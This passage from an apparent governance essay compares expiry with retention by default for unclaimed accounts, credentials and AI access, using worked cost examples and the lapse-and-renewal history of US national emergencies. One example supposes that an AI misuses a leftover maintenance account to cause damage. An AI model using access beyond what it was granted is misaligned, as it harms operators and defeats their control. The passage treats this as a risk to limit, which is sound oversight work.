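The default matters for items that nobody has claimed or reviewed by the deadline. Under expiry by default, they stop working. Under retention by default, they continue. The operator can compare the expected cost of each error:

- expected cost of expiry = chance that somebody needs the item × loss if it stops
- expected cost of retention = chance of misuse × damage from misuse + cost of keeping it

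In an invented example, no one has claimed a maintenance account after two warnings. If there is a 5% chance that somebody needs it and an outage would cost $40,000, letting it expire costs $2,000 on average. If there is a 1% chance that the AI or a thief uses it to cause $5 million of damage, keeping it costs $50,000 on average. Keeping the account would be cheaper only if the chance of misuse were below 0.04%.

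The traffic filter, by contrast, should stay on until its replacement works. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the control network still needs the filter, and losing it would cost $2 million. Letting it expire then costs $1.8 million on average. If engineers have replaced its credentials and reduced the chance of misuse to 0.1% a month, keeping it costs $55,000 a month, of which $50,000 is rent and $5,000 is expected damage.

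The two errors also differ in how soon people notice them. If a service that people use every day stops, they complain within hours, and an engineer can usually restore it. An account left open by mistake may cause no trouble for years, until someone uses it. This favours expiry wherever a short interruption is harmless and reversible, as it is for most accounts and nearly all credentials. For equipment that protects lives or the power supply, the operator should keep the function running under a human owner while the AI's access expires.

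Expiry by default can also fail if renewal is easy. A US national emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it, and for more than four decades presidents have renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress's power to end an emergency has weakened too. The 1976 text from the U.S. House of Representatives let Congress do so by a concurrent resolution, which the president doesn't sign. The current law requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

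The operator should therefore make renewal take some work. Anyone who wants to keep an item should have to name its current users, explain why no ordinary service would do, and get approval from somebody outside the team that benefits. Each renewal should cover only one item, so that nobody can extend all 40 accounts at once.
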